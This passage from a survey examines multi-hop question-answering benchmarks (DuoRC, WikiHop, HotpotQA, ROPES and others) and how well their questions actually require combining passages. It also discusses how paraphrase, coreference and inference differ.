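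DuoRC therefore has two parts that share their questions. In the Wikipedia part, which Saha and colleagues call SelfRC, the model reads the plot the question was written from. In the IMDb part, called ParaphraseRC, it reads the other plot. ParaphraseRC is larger, with 100,316 items, because an original movie and its remake can have nearly identical Wikipedia plots but different IMDb plots, and the same question is then paired with both IMDb plots. The advertised total of 186,089 question-answer pairs includes most questions at least twice.

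Saha and colleagues measured overlap as the length of the longest sequence of content words that a question shares with the plot, divided by the length of the question. It averages 38% in the Wikipedia half and 21% in the IMDb half. The IMDb plots are longer, which gives a question more chances to match, so the drop comes from the change of author and not from length. The people and things named in the question are also farther in the plot from those named in the answer, with an average distance of 13.4 words in the Wikipedia half and 45.3 in the IMDb half.

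Less word overlap between a question and a passage does not necessarily mean that the question requires more inference. One question about the film *Twelve Monkeys* asks who gives the hero, James Cole, a handgun. In the Wikipedia plot, a man called Jose "gives Cole a handgun". In the IMDb plot, Jose approaches Cole and "hands him a revolver". The IMDb sentence is worded differently from the question but still states the answer. A reader only needs to know that a revolver is a handgun and that "him" is Cole.

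Other questions need information that the IMDb plot lacks. The workers who read it marked 13% of the questions as unanswerable. One question about *Twelve Monkeys* asks where the couple plan to spend their time before the plague. The Wikipedia plot mentions the Florida Keys, but the IMDb plot gives no answer. Another asks which city Cole lives beneath as a prisoner. The workers correctly answered "Philadelphia" from the IMDb plot, although it mentions the city only as a place Cole travels to. Saha and colleagues call this an educated guess, and a model that refused to guess would lose the point.

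In DuoRC, workers who read a film's Wikipedia plot and workers who read its IMDb plot gave the same answer to only 40.7% of the questions. For another 37.8%, the two answers have no words in common. Some of the disagreement is legitimate because the two plots can describe different details. Asked where somebody worked, one worker may answer "New York City" and another "Bloomberg". But some answers are wrong. *Grid Search Hyperparameter Benchmarking of BERT, ALBERT, and LongFormer on DuoRC* (Quijano, Nguyen and Ordonez, 2021) gives an example from the film *After.Life*, whose heroine, Anna Taylor, wakes up in a funeral home. Asked for her profession, the readers of the Wikipedia plot answered "Teacher" and those of the IMDb plot answered "funeral director", which is the job of the man preparing her body.

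The appendix to the DuoRC paper contains a stranger case, from the western *Pale Rider*. One question asks how the Preacher, the film's hero, stops a man called Hull from following him. The stored answer for the IMDb half includes the words "the Preacher then scares off Hull's horse", which come from the Wikipedia plot. The wording in the IMDb plot is different. Somebody in the second group apparently had access to the Wikipedia plot, which the group was not supposed to see.

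### What the headline score combines

Saha and colleagues reported that the best reading-comprehension systems scored 37.42% F1 on DuoRC and 86% on SQuAD, and Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison in their survey. The DuoRC score covers both halves of the dataset, including many questions whose answers don't appear word for word in the text, which a model that copies spans can't get fully right. The comparison is also uneven because the DuoRC score came from BiDAF, which scored 77.30% on SQuAD in Wadhwa and colleagues' test.

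For each half, the table gives the F1 score of BiDAF trained on both halves, first on all test questions and then only on those whose answers are spans of the text.

| Part of DuoRC | All questions | Answer is a span of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia half | 54.04% | 61.45% |
| IMDb half | 24.25% | 39.34% |
| Both together | 37.42% | 51.35% |

Only the IMDb half tests the idea of parallel passages. BiDAF scored 24.25% across all the IMDb questions, well below the headline score, and its exact match was 16.33%. When the answer was a span of the text, it scored 39.34%, still 22 points below the Wikipedia half.

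Saha and colleagues tested whether BiDAF scored lower on the IMDb plots because they were longer. They used the known location of each answer to cut out a piece of the plot that contained it and was about as long as a Wikipedia plot. This gained 4.3 points of F1 over their best rule for shortening the plots, which had raised the score from 26.27% to 35.10%. The result was still about 18 points below the 57.49% that BiDAF got when trained and tested on the Wikipedia half. ParallelQA had no such check, so DuoRC is better evidence that something other than length makes parallel text hard.

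Low scores on the IMDb half may come from differences in wording between the passages or from errors in the stored answers. When Saha and colleagues trained BiDAF on the IMDb half, it scored 27.57% on span questions from that half, compared with 36.82% on the same questions when they trained it on the Wikipedia half. A model usually does best when it trains on the kind of question it will face. Saha and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of the IMDb half, but mistaken answers in the training data would have the same effect.

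Their rule for shortening plots also relied on word matching. A program first replaced pronouns with the names they stood for. The rule then kept a sentence if at least half of the question's content words had a match in it, or at least 30% if no sentence reached half. Synonyms and words with similar embeddings counted as matches. The rule kept 48% of the text and 85% of the answers. Word matching therefore still worked on the IMDb half, but it needed a dictionary of synonyms and became less precise.

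### DuoRC with stronger models

Later models did much better on the IMDb half. Fisch and colleagues included it in their 2019 contest, dropping the unanswerable questions and keeping only answers that occur in the text. Baidu's winning system scored 66.6% F1 and the organizers' BERT model scored 55.1%, although neither had trained on DuoRC. The closest result from 2018 is BiDAF's 39.34%, so a large part of the low score that year was due to the model.

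The gap between the halves did not close, however. Quijano and colleagues trained newer networks on each half and reported F1 scores of 76.4% on the Wikipedia half and 52.58% on the IMDb half, a gap of 24 points. The 2018 scores they used for comparison were 57.49% and 35.10%, a gap of 22. The comparison is rough because they used different networks for the two halves. Both scores rose by similar amounts, as one would expect if part of the gap comes from wrong answers in the key, which better reading cannot overcome. A human score would help settle this, but Quijano and colleagues note that there isn't one.

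In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the IMDb half of DuoRC, where it scored 58.4% F1. They then deleted everything except the sentences that shared the most words with the question, which left about a tenth of the text. BERT still scored 35.8%, or 61% of its original score. Under the same treatment, it kept 75% of its score on SQuAD and only 27% on HotpotQA with distractors included. By this test, DuoRC is closer to SQuAD than to HotpotQA. The comparison slightly overstates how well word matching works, because the test used Saha and colleagues' own processed version of the plots.

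In another test from the same work, shuffling the order of the sentences lowered BERT's score on the IMDb half only from 58.4% to 56.1%. Saha and colleagues had described movie plots as texts that require complex reasoning over events across many sentences. If the questions BERT answered correctly had required such reasoning, shuffling should have lowered the score more. Some of the questions BERT got wrong may well depend on the order of events, but this test doesn't measure that.

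### Low overlap and the need for both passages

DuoRC and ParallelQA both use pairs of passages, but only ParallelQA gives the model both. DuoRC uses the second text only to make a question's wording less like the passage that answers it. The second group of workers answered from the IMDb plot alone, as does the model, so no question in DuoRC can require the model to combine two passages. A difference in wording does not guarantee that a question needs two passages, or vice versa.

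Two ParallelQA questions show that a question's word overlap with its answer sentence doesn't determine whether a reader needs both passages. The question about the winner of 14 Grand Slam titles shares eight content words with a Wikipedia sentence that doesn't contain the answer, and only three (Queen's, Club and tournament) with the news sentence that does. Despite this low overlap, the news story alone is enough to answer it. The question about the President of the Cambodian People's Party shares six content words with the news sentence that names Ranariddh, more than with any other sentence in the pair. Word matching finds that sentence easily, but the sentence names two men, and a reader needs the Wikipedia passage to choose between them.

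If the aim is to test inference across passages, the sentence-retrieval test would therefore misclassify both questions, counting the tennis question as hard and the Cambodian one as easy. ParallelQA's low retrieval scores are good evidence that its questions do not closely paraphrase the sentences that answer them, but they are no evidence that a reader needs both passages.

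## Two passages joined by a shared entity or a general rule

The two passages in a ParallelQA pair describe the same people, so one of them often contains everything a question asks for. Benchmark builders can avoid this by pairing passages that contain different facts and asking questions that can be answered only by combining them. Three benchmarks from 2017 to 2019 attempt this. WikiHop and HotpotQA join passages through a shared entity, such as a person or place, which the first passage identifies and the second describes. ROPES joins them through a general rule, which one passage states and the reader applies to a case in the other.

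### WikiHop

In *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) built WikiHop's queries from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). Instead of writing questions, they removed the object from each triple to get a query with a known answer, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?). They dropped every fact whose answer appears in the subject's own Wikipedia article, so that a reader would have to look elsewhere.

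To find the other passages, Welbl and colleagues built a graph that links each Wikipedia article to the entities it mentions, and each entity to the article about it. A program starts at the query's subject and follows links through chains of up to three articles, looking for every entity of the right type. For this query, that means anything that appears as the country in another fact. The entities it finds become the answer options, and the opening paragraphs of the articles on the way to them become the passages. If the program never reached the correct answer, the researchers discarded the query.

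The article on the Hanging Gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. Mumbai's article places the city in India, while the Arabian Sea's article names India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. All four countries become options for where the gardens are, and a reader has to notice that the gardens are in Mumbai and only overlook the sea. Without the other three countries, a model could answer by picking the only country in the text. On average, a training query has 13.7 passages and 19.8 options.

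Welbl and colleagues then looked for ways to answer the queries without reading the passages. The United States was the answer to most of the "country" queries, so they left out articles about it and limited every answer to 0.1% of the dataset. A less obvious problem was that the graph made certain articles tend to appear alongside certain answers, whatever the query. For example, if the article on London was among the passages, the answer was probably the United Kingdom.

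For each pair of article and candidate answer, they counted the training queries in which the article was among the passages and the candidate was the correct answer. A program that chose the candidate with the highest count for any article present got 74.6% right without using the query or the text of the passages. To remove this link between articles and answers, they discarded every query containing an article-candidate pair with a count above 20. This cut the training set from 527,773 queries to 43,738 and the program's accuracy to 36.7%.

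That is still three times the accuracy of random choice (11.5%). Always choosing the most common training answer for the relation did slightly better, at 38.8%. BiDAF, the stronger of the two neural networks they tested, scored 42.9%, so reading the passages added only about four points. Both it and the other network, FastQA, copied a span from the passages without using the list of options.

A second version of the data gives better evidence that BiDAF was using the passages. Welbl and colleagues replaced every candidate's name with a placeholder such as "MASK7", which stayed the same within a query but changed between queries. This made the most common answer useless, and the rule that relied on it fell to 12.0%. BiDAF rose to 54.5%, probably in part because a one-word placeholder is easier to copy than a long name.

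Welbl and colleagues compare this 54.5% with a human accuracy of 85.0%, but BiDAF's score is for the whole test set and the human score is for 100 questions that crowd workers had already checked. BiDAF scored 59.8% on the checked part of the test set, and humans scored 74% on 100 unchecked questions. The gap is therefore about 25 points on checked questions and 20 on unchecked ones, both smaller than the 30 points in their comparison.

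Three crowd workers read each fact with the chain of articles leading to it and judged whether it followed from the text and whether it needed more than one article. Where a majority agreed, 59.8% of the facts followed from the text, 14.2% were likely and 25.9% did not follow. Of the facts that followed or were likely, the workers judged that 44.1% needed only one article. One such fact is that Witold Cichy is a citizen of Poland. The chain runs through his birthplace, a town in southern Poland, but his own article already calls him a Polish footballer. The first filter missed this because it searched for the word "Poland". The checked test set contains only queries that at least two of the three workers thought followed from the text and needed several articles.

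Welbl and colleagues also deleted every passage that contained no candidate answer, which removed many of the passages that begin a path. BiDAF's score on the placeholder version fell from 54.5% to 44.6%, and they concluded that the model could combine information across documents. But on the checked questions, which people had judged to need several passages, its score fell only from 59.8% to 57.7%. The drop should have been largest on these questions if BiDAF had been connecting passages.

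MedHop applies the same method to drug interactions described in medical abstracts, but has only 2,508 queries. No abstract mentions both drugs in an interacting pair, so a program that matched words with a single abstract scored 9.0%, worse than random choice at 13.9%. The design still left an easier way to the answer, since always naming the drug that was most often the answer in training scored 58.4%, more than either network scored on the original names.

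### HotpotQA

WikiHop's questions can only cover relations that Wikidata records. Yang and colleagues wanted questions in ordinary language about anything an article might say, so they had crowd workers write them. In early trials they gave workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but most sets did not allow a meaningful question that needed more than one paragraph. They then chose pairs of paragraphs carefully instead.

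The HotpotQA team collected the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article. If article A links to article B, the text of A usually states some relation to the subject of B, which can then serve as the bridge entity. Some links make poor pairs, because articles that link to a country often have little in common with it, and workers struggle to ask about technical subjects such as the internet protocol IPv4. The team therefore tried sample pairs from 591 categories of popular pages and kept the categories that usually allowed a suitable question.

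For three quarters of the questions, a program picked a bridge entity from these pages and then an article that linked to it. A worker read both paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, gave the answer and marked the sentences that supported it. The other quarter are comparison questions, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" For these, the program drew two entities from one of 42 hand-picked lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth.

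Yang and colleagues added yes/no comparisons to this quarter of the questions because some comparisons, such as which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK, can be answered from only one article.

The bridge questions have no such safeguard. The example that opens Yang and colleagues' paper asks for the earlier band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the release of its album "Apple". One paragraph says that Mother Love Bone's singer, Andrew Wood, died days before the album was due. The other is about an album by the band Malfunkshun, and says that the band's lead singer, "Andrew Wood (later of Mother Love Bone)", had died of an overdose. A reader is meant to learn Wood's name from the first paragraph and use it to find Malfunkshun in the second. But the second paragraph is enough to answer the question, because it mentions only one member of Mother Love Bone, says that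 he died and names his earlier band.

Another of their examples asks which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed "The Cobra". They describe this type of question as one answered by checking several properties. But the paragraph on Dave Parker gives the nickname, which is enough to identify him, so a reader doesn't need to check his team in the other paragraph.

Yang and colleagues knew that some questions needed only one paragraph. A small group of prolific workers had written more than 70% of the data, so the researchers sampled three to ten questions from each of them. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, they labeled all of that worker's questions easy. They kept these 18,089 questions, about 16% of the 112,779 total, for training only. They also moved 56,814 questions that their own model answered confidently into the training set. The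 7,405 development questions and two test sets of the same size come from the remaining questions.

They then classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand and judged that 92 needed reasoning over more than one paragraph. Of the 100, 42 required the reader to identify a bridge entity first and 27 were comparisons. Six needed only one paragraph, and two had no answer in the text. The 92% estimate comes from reading the questions and their paragraphs, without testing whether anyone could answer with one paragraph removed. By that standard, the Cobra question counts as multi-hop. *HopWeaver* notes that later work showed single-hop reasoning solves many of the dataset's questions.

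Distractors should make such shortcuts harder by adding other possible answers. HotpotQA chooses its eight distractors by TF-IDF, so they match the question's wording but may not contain another possible answer. When Yang and colleagues removed them and left only the two supporting paragraphs, their model's F1 on the development set rose from 58.3% to 63.6%. In WikiHop, where every wrong option is the same type as the answer, giving BiDAF only the articles on the path to the answer raised its accuracy on the placeholder version from 54.5% to 81.2%. The models and metrics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that irrelevant text lowers scores much less than text containing a plausible wrong answer.

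### 2WikiMultihopQA

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, combined the two approaches. They filled question templates with Wikidata facts and used Wikipedia summaries as the passages. For a bridge question, the first passage must mention the bridge entity but not the answer, and the second must contain the answer. They also considered the type of the supporting articles when choosing distractors, a step not used in building HotpotQA.

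The result, 2WikiMultihopQA, has 192,606 questions. Some rely on one of 28 logical rules, such as

father(a, b) and father(b, c) ⇒ grandfather(a, c).

A reader can identify the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter by learning from one passage that his father was the 6th Earl and from another that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th Earl. Neither passage needs to contain the word "grandfather".

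Ho and colleagues tested the questions with a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't combine two. It scored 55.9% F1, compared with 64.6% on HotpotQA, and they concluded that many of their questions require multi-hop reasoning. However, they had already moved the 154,878 questions that the same kind of model solved, about 80%, into the training set, so the score is lower partly because they selected questions that such a model had failed. They also found that the text did not support the Wikidata fact in 8 of 100 sampled questions. In one case, the passage describes Rakel Dink as the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, but the fact that Hrant Dink was her husband comes from Wikidata.

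### ROPES

In ROPES, the reader has to learn the general rule from one of the passages instead of already knowing it. Lin, Tafjord and colleagues (2019) introduced the benchmark in *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations*. To find passages that state such rules, they searched science textbooks and Wikipedia for phrases such as "leads to" and "increases". They kept paragraphs that stated at least one cause and effect or a similar relation, and most of these were about physics, chemistry or biology.

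Crowd workers chose one of these background passages, invented a short situation in which the relation applied, and wrote questions that needed both texts. One background passage explains that animals carrying pollen made fertilization much more efficient than wind did. In the situation, a guide tells a visitor to a national park that category A flowers spread pollen by wind and category B flowers by animals. One question asks whether category B flowers would have more or less efficient fertilization than category A. The answer, "more", is copied from the question, as answers in ROPES come from the question or the situation, never from the background.

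Ren, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Reasoning over Paragraph Effects in Situation*, divide the reasoning into five steps. For the flowers, a reader would:

1. find the things to compare (categories A and B);
2. find the cause and the effect in the background (animal pollination and efficient fertilization);
3. work out how they are related (more of the cause brings more of the effect);
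4. compare the two things on the cause (only B has animal pollination);
5. draw the conclusion about the effect (B's fertilization is more efficient).

Lin and colleagues encouraged workers to write questions in minimal pairs, where a small change to the question changes the answer. For example, replacing "more" with "less" in "Which category of flowers would be more likely to have brightly colored petals?" changes the answer from category B to category A. The benchmark has 14,322 questions.

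The best model was the large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with extra training on school reading exams. It scored 61.6% F1, against 89.0% for people. Most questions have two sensible answers, so Lin and colleagues describe this as little better than a guess. Without the extra training, the large model scored 61.1%, and 60.4% when they deleted the background passage.

The test scores can't show that the questions do not need the background, because a model that does little better than guessing can't score much lower when a passage is removed. On the development set, where the large model scored 70.2%, deleting the background lowered its score by 15 points, so it was using the passage there. A human score without the background would be more informative, because people who remember their school biology could answer the flower question from the situation alone.

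The two sets differ because Lin and colleagues changed how they divided the data. They had first divided it by situation, but models scored well by learning the habits of workers who had written many questions. So they gave each set its own writers, with seven for training, two for development and two for testing. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs*, found that under the new division, noun phrases such as "category B" made up 84% of the answers in the training set and 85% in the development set, but only 47% in the test set. Far more of the test answers were words like "lower" or "increase", which usually come from the question, so a model trained to copy names from the situation is badly prepared for them.

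Liu and colleagues recommend using the development set as the ordinary test and the official test set to measure how well models handle unfamiliar questions. They also built a model that selects the relevant parts of the background, then combines them with the situation. With the development set held out as a test, this model matched the stored answer on 65.2% of questions, compared with 56.2% for plain RoBERTa. On the official test set, its gain over RoBERTa was only three points. Each set had two writers, so either result may depend as much on those writers as on the reasoning.

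### What each link demands

In a bridge question, one passage states the answer and the other only identifies the entity to look up. As in ParallelQA, a reader can skip the identifying passage if the answer passage contains only one possible answer. WikiHop reduces this risk by including other candidate answers of the same type. HotpotQA has only distractor passages chosen because they share words with the question.

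In the flower example, the reader has to infer that category B is fertilized more efficiently, because neither passage states it. Guessing is more of a problem because there are usually only two plausible answers. A general rule is also easier to know in advance than the identity of an earl's father, because textbooks and encyclopedias repeat such rules, which have probably appeared many times in a language model's training data.

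The designs also differ in how they limit word overlap. A WikiHop query is a database entry, so no one wrote it by rewording a sentence. Even so, choosing an option by matching the query and each option against single passages gave the right answer 43.8% of the time before the filtering and 25.6% after, still more than double the rate for random choice.

HotpotQA's workers wrote questions with both paragraphs in front of them, and the procedure did not limit how much wording they reused. The TF-IDF distractors partly make up for this, because several paragraphs share the question's vocabulary. This fits the earlier finding by Sugawara and colleagues that BERT lost most of its HotpotQA score when it saw only the sentences most similar to the question.

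The minimal pairs in ROPES control for word overlap most directly. Two questions that differ only in "more" and "less" otherwise share the same words with every sentence, so a program that ignores that one word gives both the same answer and gets at most one right. However, the pairs control only the last step, which is working out which way the effect goes. Word matching can still find the relevant part of the background, because in 67 of 100 questions that Lin and colleagues examined, the situation mentioned the cause or effect explicitly. For example, one background passage says what happens as decibel levels get higher, and its situation has music playing "in high decibel".

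### Pairs and questions chosen by language models

Language models can now write such questions in a few seconds each, and recent work focuses on choosing good pairs and rejecting bad questions. *OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea behind WikiHop. A program extracts a graph of facts from a set of paragraphs and picks a path through it. A language model must then write a question whose answer appears word for word in the text and can be reached only by following the path. Because the path fixes the answer in advance, the model can't write a good question and then answer it incorrectly. About 165,000 of the resulting questions need more than one passage, but Savkin and colleagues use them to train small models, not as a benchmark.

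*HopWeaver* works from raw text without a database. A model picks a bridge entity in one document and writes a search query for a second document d, which the system ranks by

score(d) = λ₁ · sim(q, d) − λ₂ · sim(d, s) − λ₃ · max sim(d, d′).

Here sim measures similarity, q is the query, s is the first document, d′ ranges over the documents already selected, and the λs are weights. Documents score higher if they match the query and lower if they repeat the first document or one another, so the formula favors the kind of pair that ParallelQA lacked. The model writes one question from each document, then merges the two into a question that does not name the bridge entity.

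Checks on the finished questions vary in strength. In *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) linked biomedical papers and screened 14,365 candidate pairings. They rejected 693, mostly because the link between the papers was weak or unnecessary. A final validation step rejected nothing. The system in *DocSkill* (2026) writes questions that span two to four pages of a long document, and an evaluator scores each on four criteria, including whether it needs more than one page.

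*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes questions from a company's own documents to test systems that search a document collection before answering. The pipeline, TRIAD, picks a document, retrieves others with similar content and asks a language model to name a topic that connects them. The model then writes a question and answer of a requested type, such as a comparison or a chain in which one fact leads to the next.

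A second model first checks whether the answer is correct, whether the documents support it and whether the question needs all of them. It then tests whether any one document would be enough, and rejects the question if so. The writer receives the reasons for a rejection and gets one more attempt before TRIAD discards the question.

Brehme and Jatowt ran TRIAD on the documents from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It accepted 481 of 703 HotpotQA questions and 478 of 723 MuSiQue questions. The single-document test rejected 97 and 74 questions, respectively. People then reviewed 100 accepted questions from each set and judged that 91% of the HotpotQA questions and 85% of the MuSiQue questions needed several documents. So roughly one accepted question in eight did not need several documents, although the single-document test was meant to reject such questions. That is about twice the 6% of single-paragraph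 questions that Yang and colleagues estimated for their own data, but far below the 44.1% that crowd workers found in WikiHop before the final selection.

The documents needed to answer TRIAD's questions are also much easier to find. The same search system retrieved 91% of the needed documents for TRIAD's HotpotQA questions and 19% for the original questions. Brehme and Jatowt suggest that this is because TRIAD selects documents that are already similar to each other. A similarity-based search then finds them together, whereas the original bridge questions often require a search for something the question does not name.

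The validator's advice can remove a hop. It rejected one question about "the actress who received an Academy Award nomination for Best Supporting Actress" because the description fits many people, and proposed using her name instead. Her name makes the question clear, but the reader no longer has to work out who she is. In another case, the writer revised a rejected question to ask which of two breeds, the Romanian Raven Shepherd Dog or the Tsigai sheep, is "the leading breed in Moldova". The document that names the leading breed is enough to answer this. The same flaw led Yang and colleagues to add yes/no comparisons in 2018.

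## Inference compared with coreference and paraphrase

Some questions that need two passages only require the reader to recognize that two names refer to the same person. Others require the reader to reach a conclusion that neither passage states. Benchmark papers often call both inference, so the distinction between inference, coreference and paraphrase matters.

### Paraphrase

A paraphrase conveys the same meaning in different words. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) distinguish strict paraphrases, which must have exactly the same meaning, from the broad sense common in linguistics, which requires only approximate equivalence. They list 25 kinds of change that produce broad paraphrases. The most familiar is replacing a word with a synonym, as when "Google bought YouTube" becomes "Google acquired YouTube".

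Some kinds of rewording look more like reasoning than swapping synonyms does. "Google bought YouTube" can become "YouTube was sold to Google", which describes the same deal from the other side. Bhagat and Hovy call this converse substitution. A writer can also replace a pronoun with the noun it stands for, or use outside knowledge to replace "the government" with "Bush". Two annotators judged ten sentence pairs of each kind and accepted 95% of the synonym changes as paraphrases, 75% of the converse ones and 70% of the pronoun ones. Whether any sentence paraphrases a question therefore depends on how broadly one defines "paraphrase".

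In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) count a question as paraphrasing if a single sentence of the article paraphrases or entails it. They sorted 1,000 questions each from NewsQA and SQuAD by hand, and put any question that fitted two categories in the harder one.

| What the question needs | NewsQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 32.7% | 39.8% |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 27.0% | 34.3% |
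| Inference from incomplete information | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Synthesis of several sentences | 20.7% | 11.9% |
| No answer, or no unique answer | 6.4% | 5.4% |

About 60% of the NewsQA questions and 74% of the SQuAD questions could be answered from one sentence with at most some rewording. Some questions classed as synthesis are also easy. One asks where Brittanee Drexel is from. A sentence in the article mentions the mother of a high school student from Rochester, New York, and the next sentence names the student. The reader only has to notice that both sentences are about the same girl, which is coreference.

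### Coreference and referential inference

*Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Wu, Moosavi and colleagues, 2020) defines coreference resolution as finding different expressions that refer to the same real-world entity. In one of the paper's passages, John Motteux buys an estate and later leaves it to a son of "his close friend, Emily Lamb". To identify Lamb's friend, a reader has to link "his" to Motteux.

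The expressions can also be in different documents, and they can refer to events as well as people. Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026) compare 12 datasets for this task in *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets*, and describe an event by its participants, action, place and time. ECB+, the standard dataset, links two mentions of an event only if the event and all these details match, while three of the 12 datasets also accept near-identity. A simple rule that links mentions with the same main word did almost equally well on events as on people and things, although researchers have often treated events as harder to link.

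Referential inference is the process of working out what an expression refers to, whereas coreference is a relation between two expressions, which may be obvious (a repeated surname) or take several steps to establish. Wadhwa and colleagues place coreference under referential inference in their list of eight types:

| Type of inference | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Bill Clinton's wife is Hillary Clinton | A link between the expression and the entity |
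| Figurative | All the world's a stage | Knowledge of common metaphors |
| Part-whole | A dog is an animal | Knowledge of how categories relate |
| Numeric | 60 seconds is a minute | Units and basic arithmetic |
| Lexical | "Apple" as a fruit or a company | The surrounding words |
| Denotation | An olive branch stands for peace | World knowledge and context |
| Spatial | Berlin is in Germany, which is in Europe | World knowledge and spatial rules |
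| Temporal | World War II came before the Cold War | World knowledge and rules about time |

ParallelQA sensibly started with the referential type, because a writer can usually put everything needed to identify a person into the two texts, while most of the other types rely on the reader's prior knowledge.

### Bridging inference

Psychologists who study reading have a related idea called bridging inference. Clark (1975), in *Bridging*, explains it through an implicit agreement between speaker and listener. When a speaker says "the man", the listener expects to know already which man is meant. If nothing in memory fits, the listener constructs something that does. After "I looked into the room", the listener easily understands "the ceiling" because rooms have ceilings. After "John died yesterday", the listener must infer from "The murderer got away" that somebody killed John.

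Clark says even "I met a man yesterday. The man told me a story" requires a bridge, though a tiny one, because "the man" could in principle be somebody else. On this view, coreference is the simplest case of inference. Clark also proposes that listeners stop at the shortest bridge consistent with what the speaker could expect them to know.

Howard, Martin and colleagues (2026) draw the line differently in *Inferential Processing in Autistic and Non-Autistic Readers*, reserving "bridging" for inferring an event that causally connects two sentences. If Sally forgot her umbrella and arrived with soaking hair, the reader infers that it rained. They treat coreference as a low-level inference based on the text rather than on world knowledge. In the studies they review, autistic readers mostly matched other readers on text-based inferences but were often slower or less accurate on knowledge-based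 ones. This is some evidence that the two kinds of inference draw on different mental processes, although language skills and age also affected the results.

Coreference and paraphrase are both different from the bridge entity in HotpotQA. Reading researchers use the term intertextual integration for work across several texts. *The Contribution of Executive Functions When Reading Multiple Texts*, a literature review, defines it as "connecting, combining, or organizing information from different texts". This definition covers everything from spotting a shared name to reconciling two conflicting accounts.

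Inference in the narrow sense produces a conclusion that neither text states. Strictly, two texts entail a conclusion if it must be true whenever both texts are true. Researchers in natural language processing often require only that a person who reads the texts would judge the conclusion most likely true.

### The Malawi question

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate their method with two passages about Malawi. The Wikipedia fragment is a short biography of Hastings Kamuzu Banda, who led the country from 1961 to 1994. The news story describes the end of the campaign before an election on May 17. The question is "Who emerged victorious between the MCP and UDF?" and the expected answer is the UDF, the United Democratic Front. The intended reasoning has five steps:

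1. Banda was president of the MCP, the Malawi Congress Party (Wikipedia).
2. Banda ran in the democratic elections and lost (Wikipedia).
3. Those elections are the ones in the news story.
4. Bakili Muluzi was the challenger favored to win (news story), so he is the man who beat Banda.
5. Muluzi belonged to the UDF (news story), so the UDF won.

This inference requires more than coreference. The MCP is a party and Banda is a person, so step 1 relies on the association between a party and its leader. Step 3 links two mentions of an event. The participant, action and place match, but the Wikipedia fragment has no date for the vote and the news story has no year, so a reader has to infer from context that the event is the same. In the Wikipedia fragment, the elections follow a referendum that ended Banda's one-party state, and in the news story the campaign brings in multiparty politics.

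The argument fails at step 4. Neither passage states that Muluzi won, and favorites sometimes lose. Muluzi did win, with 47% of the vote to Banda's 33%, but a third candidate, Chakufwa Chihana, took 19%, and nothing in the two passages rules out a victory for someone like him. The conclusion would follow if the news story had described Banda and Muluzi as the only candidates, but that would have been false. The answer is plausible, which is enough for the looser test, but it is not entailed, as the strict test requires.

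Although this question best illustrates a long chain of inference across two passages, a reader can get it right from either passage alone. The question offers two parties and implies that one of them won. The Wikipedia fragment reports that the MCP's leader lost, which leaves the UDF, so the reader can skip steps 3 to 5. A model that copies spans needs the news story only to find the letters "UDF". A reader with only the news story would also guess the UDF, because its candidate was the favorite.

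### Whether such questions go "beyond co-reference"

Wadhwa and colleagues claim that questions on parallel passages require inference that "goes beyond co-reference". Their argument has four parts:

1. Texts from different sources describe the same person or event in different terms.
2. If a question takes its terms from one text and asks for a fact in the other, no single sentence paraphrases it.
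3. Without such a sentence, the reader has to combine the two passages.
4. Combining them takes more than recognizing that two expressions refer to the same thing.

The claim about different terms is plausible, and ParallelQA's low word overlap supports it. The claim about paraphrase holds for many of the questions but not all. For example, another Malawi question, "What brought multiparty politics to Malawi after three decades?", clearly paraphrases the opening of the news story, which describes a campaign "bringing multiparty politics to a country" that Banda had ruled for three decades. The third claim doesn't follow from the second, because a question may have no paraphrase in the text and still need only one passage, as the tennis questions did.

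The fourth claim is the most important, and the obvious objection to it is that many of the questions seem to require only replacing a description with a name and then matching one sentence. In the question about the envoy to Bosnia, for example, replacing the description of the UN with its name leads to the phrase "UN envoy Yasushi Akashi" in the news story. The table applies the same procedure to seven of the questions printed in the paper.

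| What the question asks | Name to put in | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Who the most powerful organization sent to Bosnia | UN | Match one sentence |
| Which state the president who was a Rhodes scholar came from | Clinton | Match one sentence |
| Where the successor of the League of Nations set an exclusion zone | UN | Match one sentence |
| What the MCP leader asked of Malawians | Banda | Match one sentence |
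| Who "Pistol Pete" lost to at Queen's Club | Sampras | Turn "Martin beat Sampras" into "Sampras lost to Martin" |
| Who joined the President of the Cambodian People's Party in peace talks | Hun Sen | Pick the other man named in the sentence |
| Which of the MCP and UDF won | Banda | Match the elections and infer who beat him |

The objection is right about the first four rows, but those questions aren't trivial. To replace the description, a reader has to find out who fits it, which is referential inference as Wadhwa and colleagues define it. The models that answered "The UN" to the Bosnian question completed only this step. The questions in those rows test only coreference across documents.

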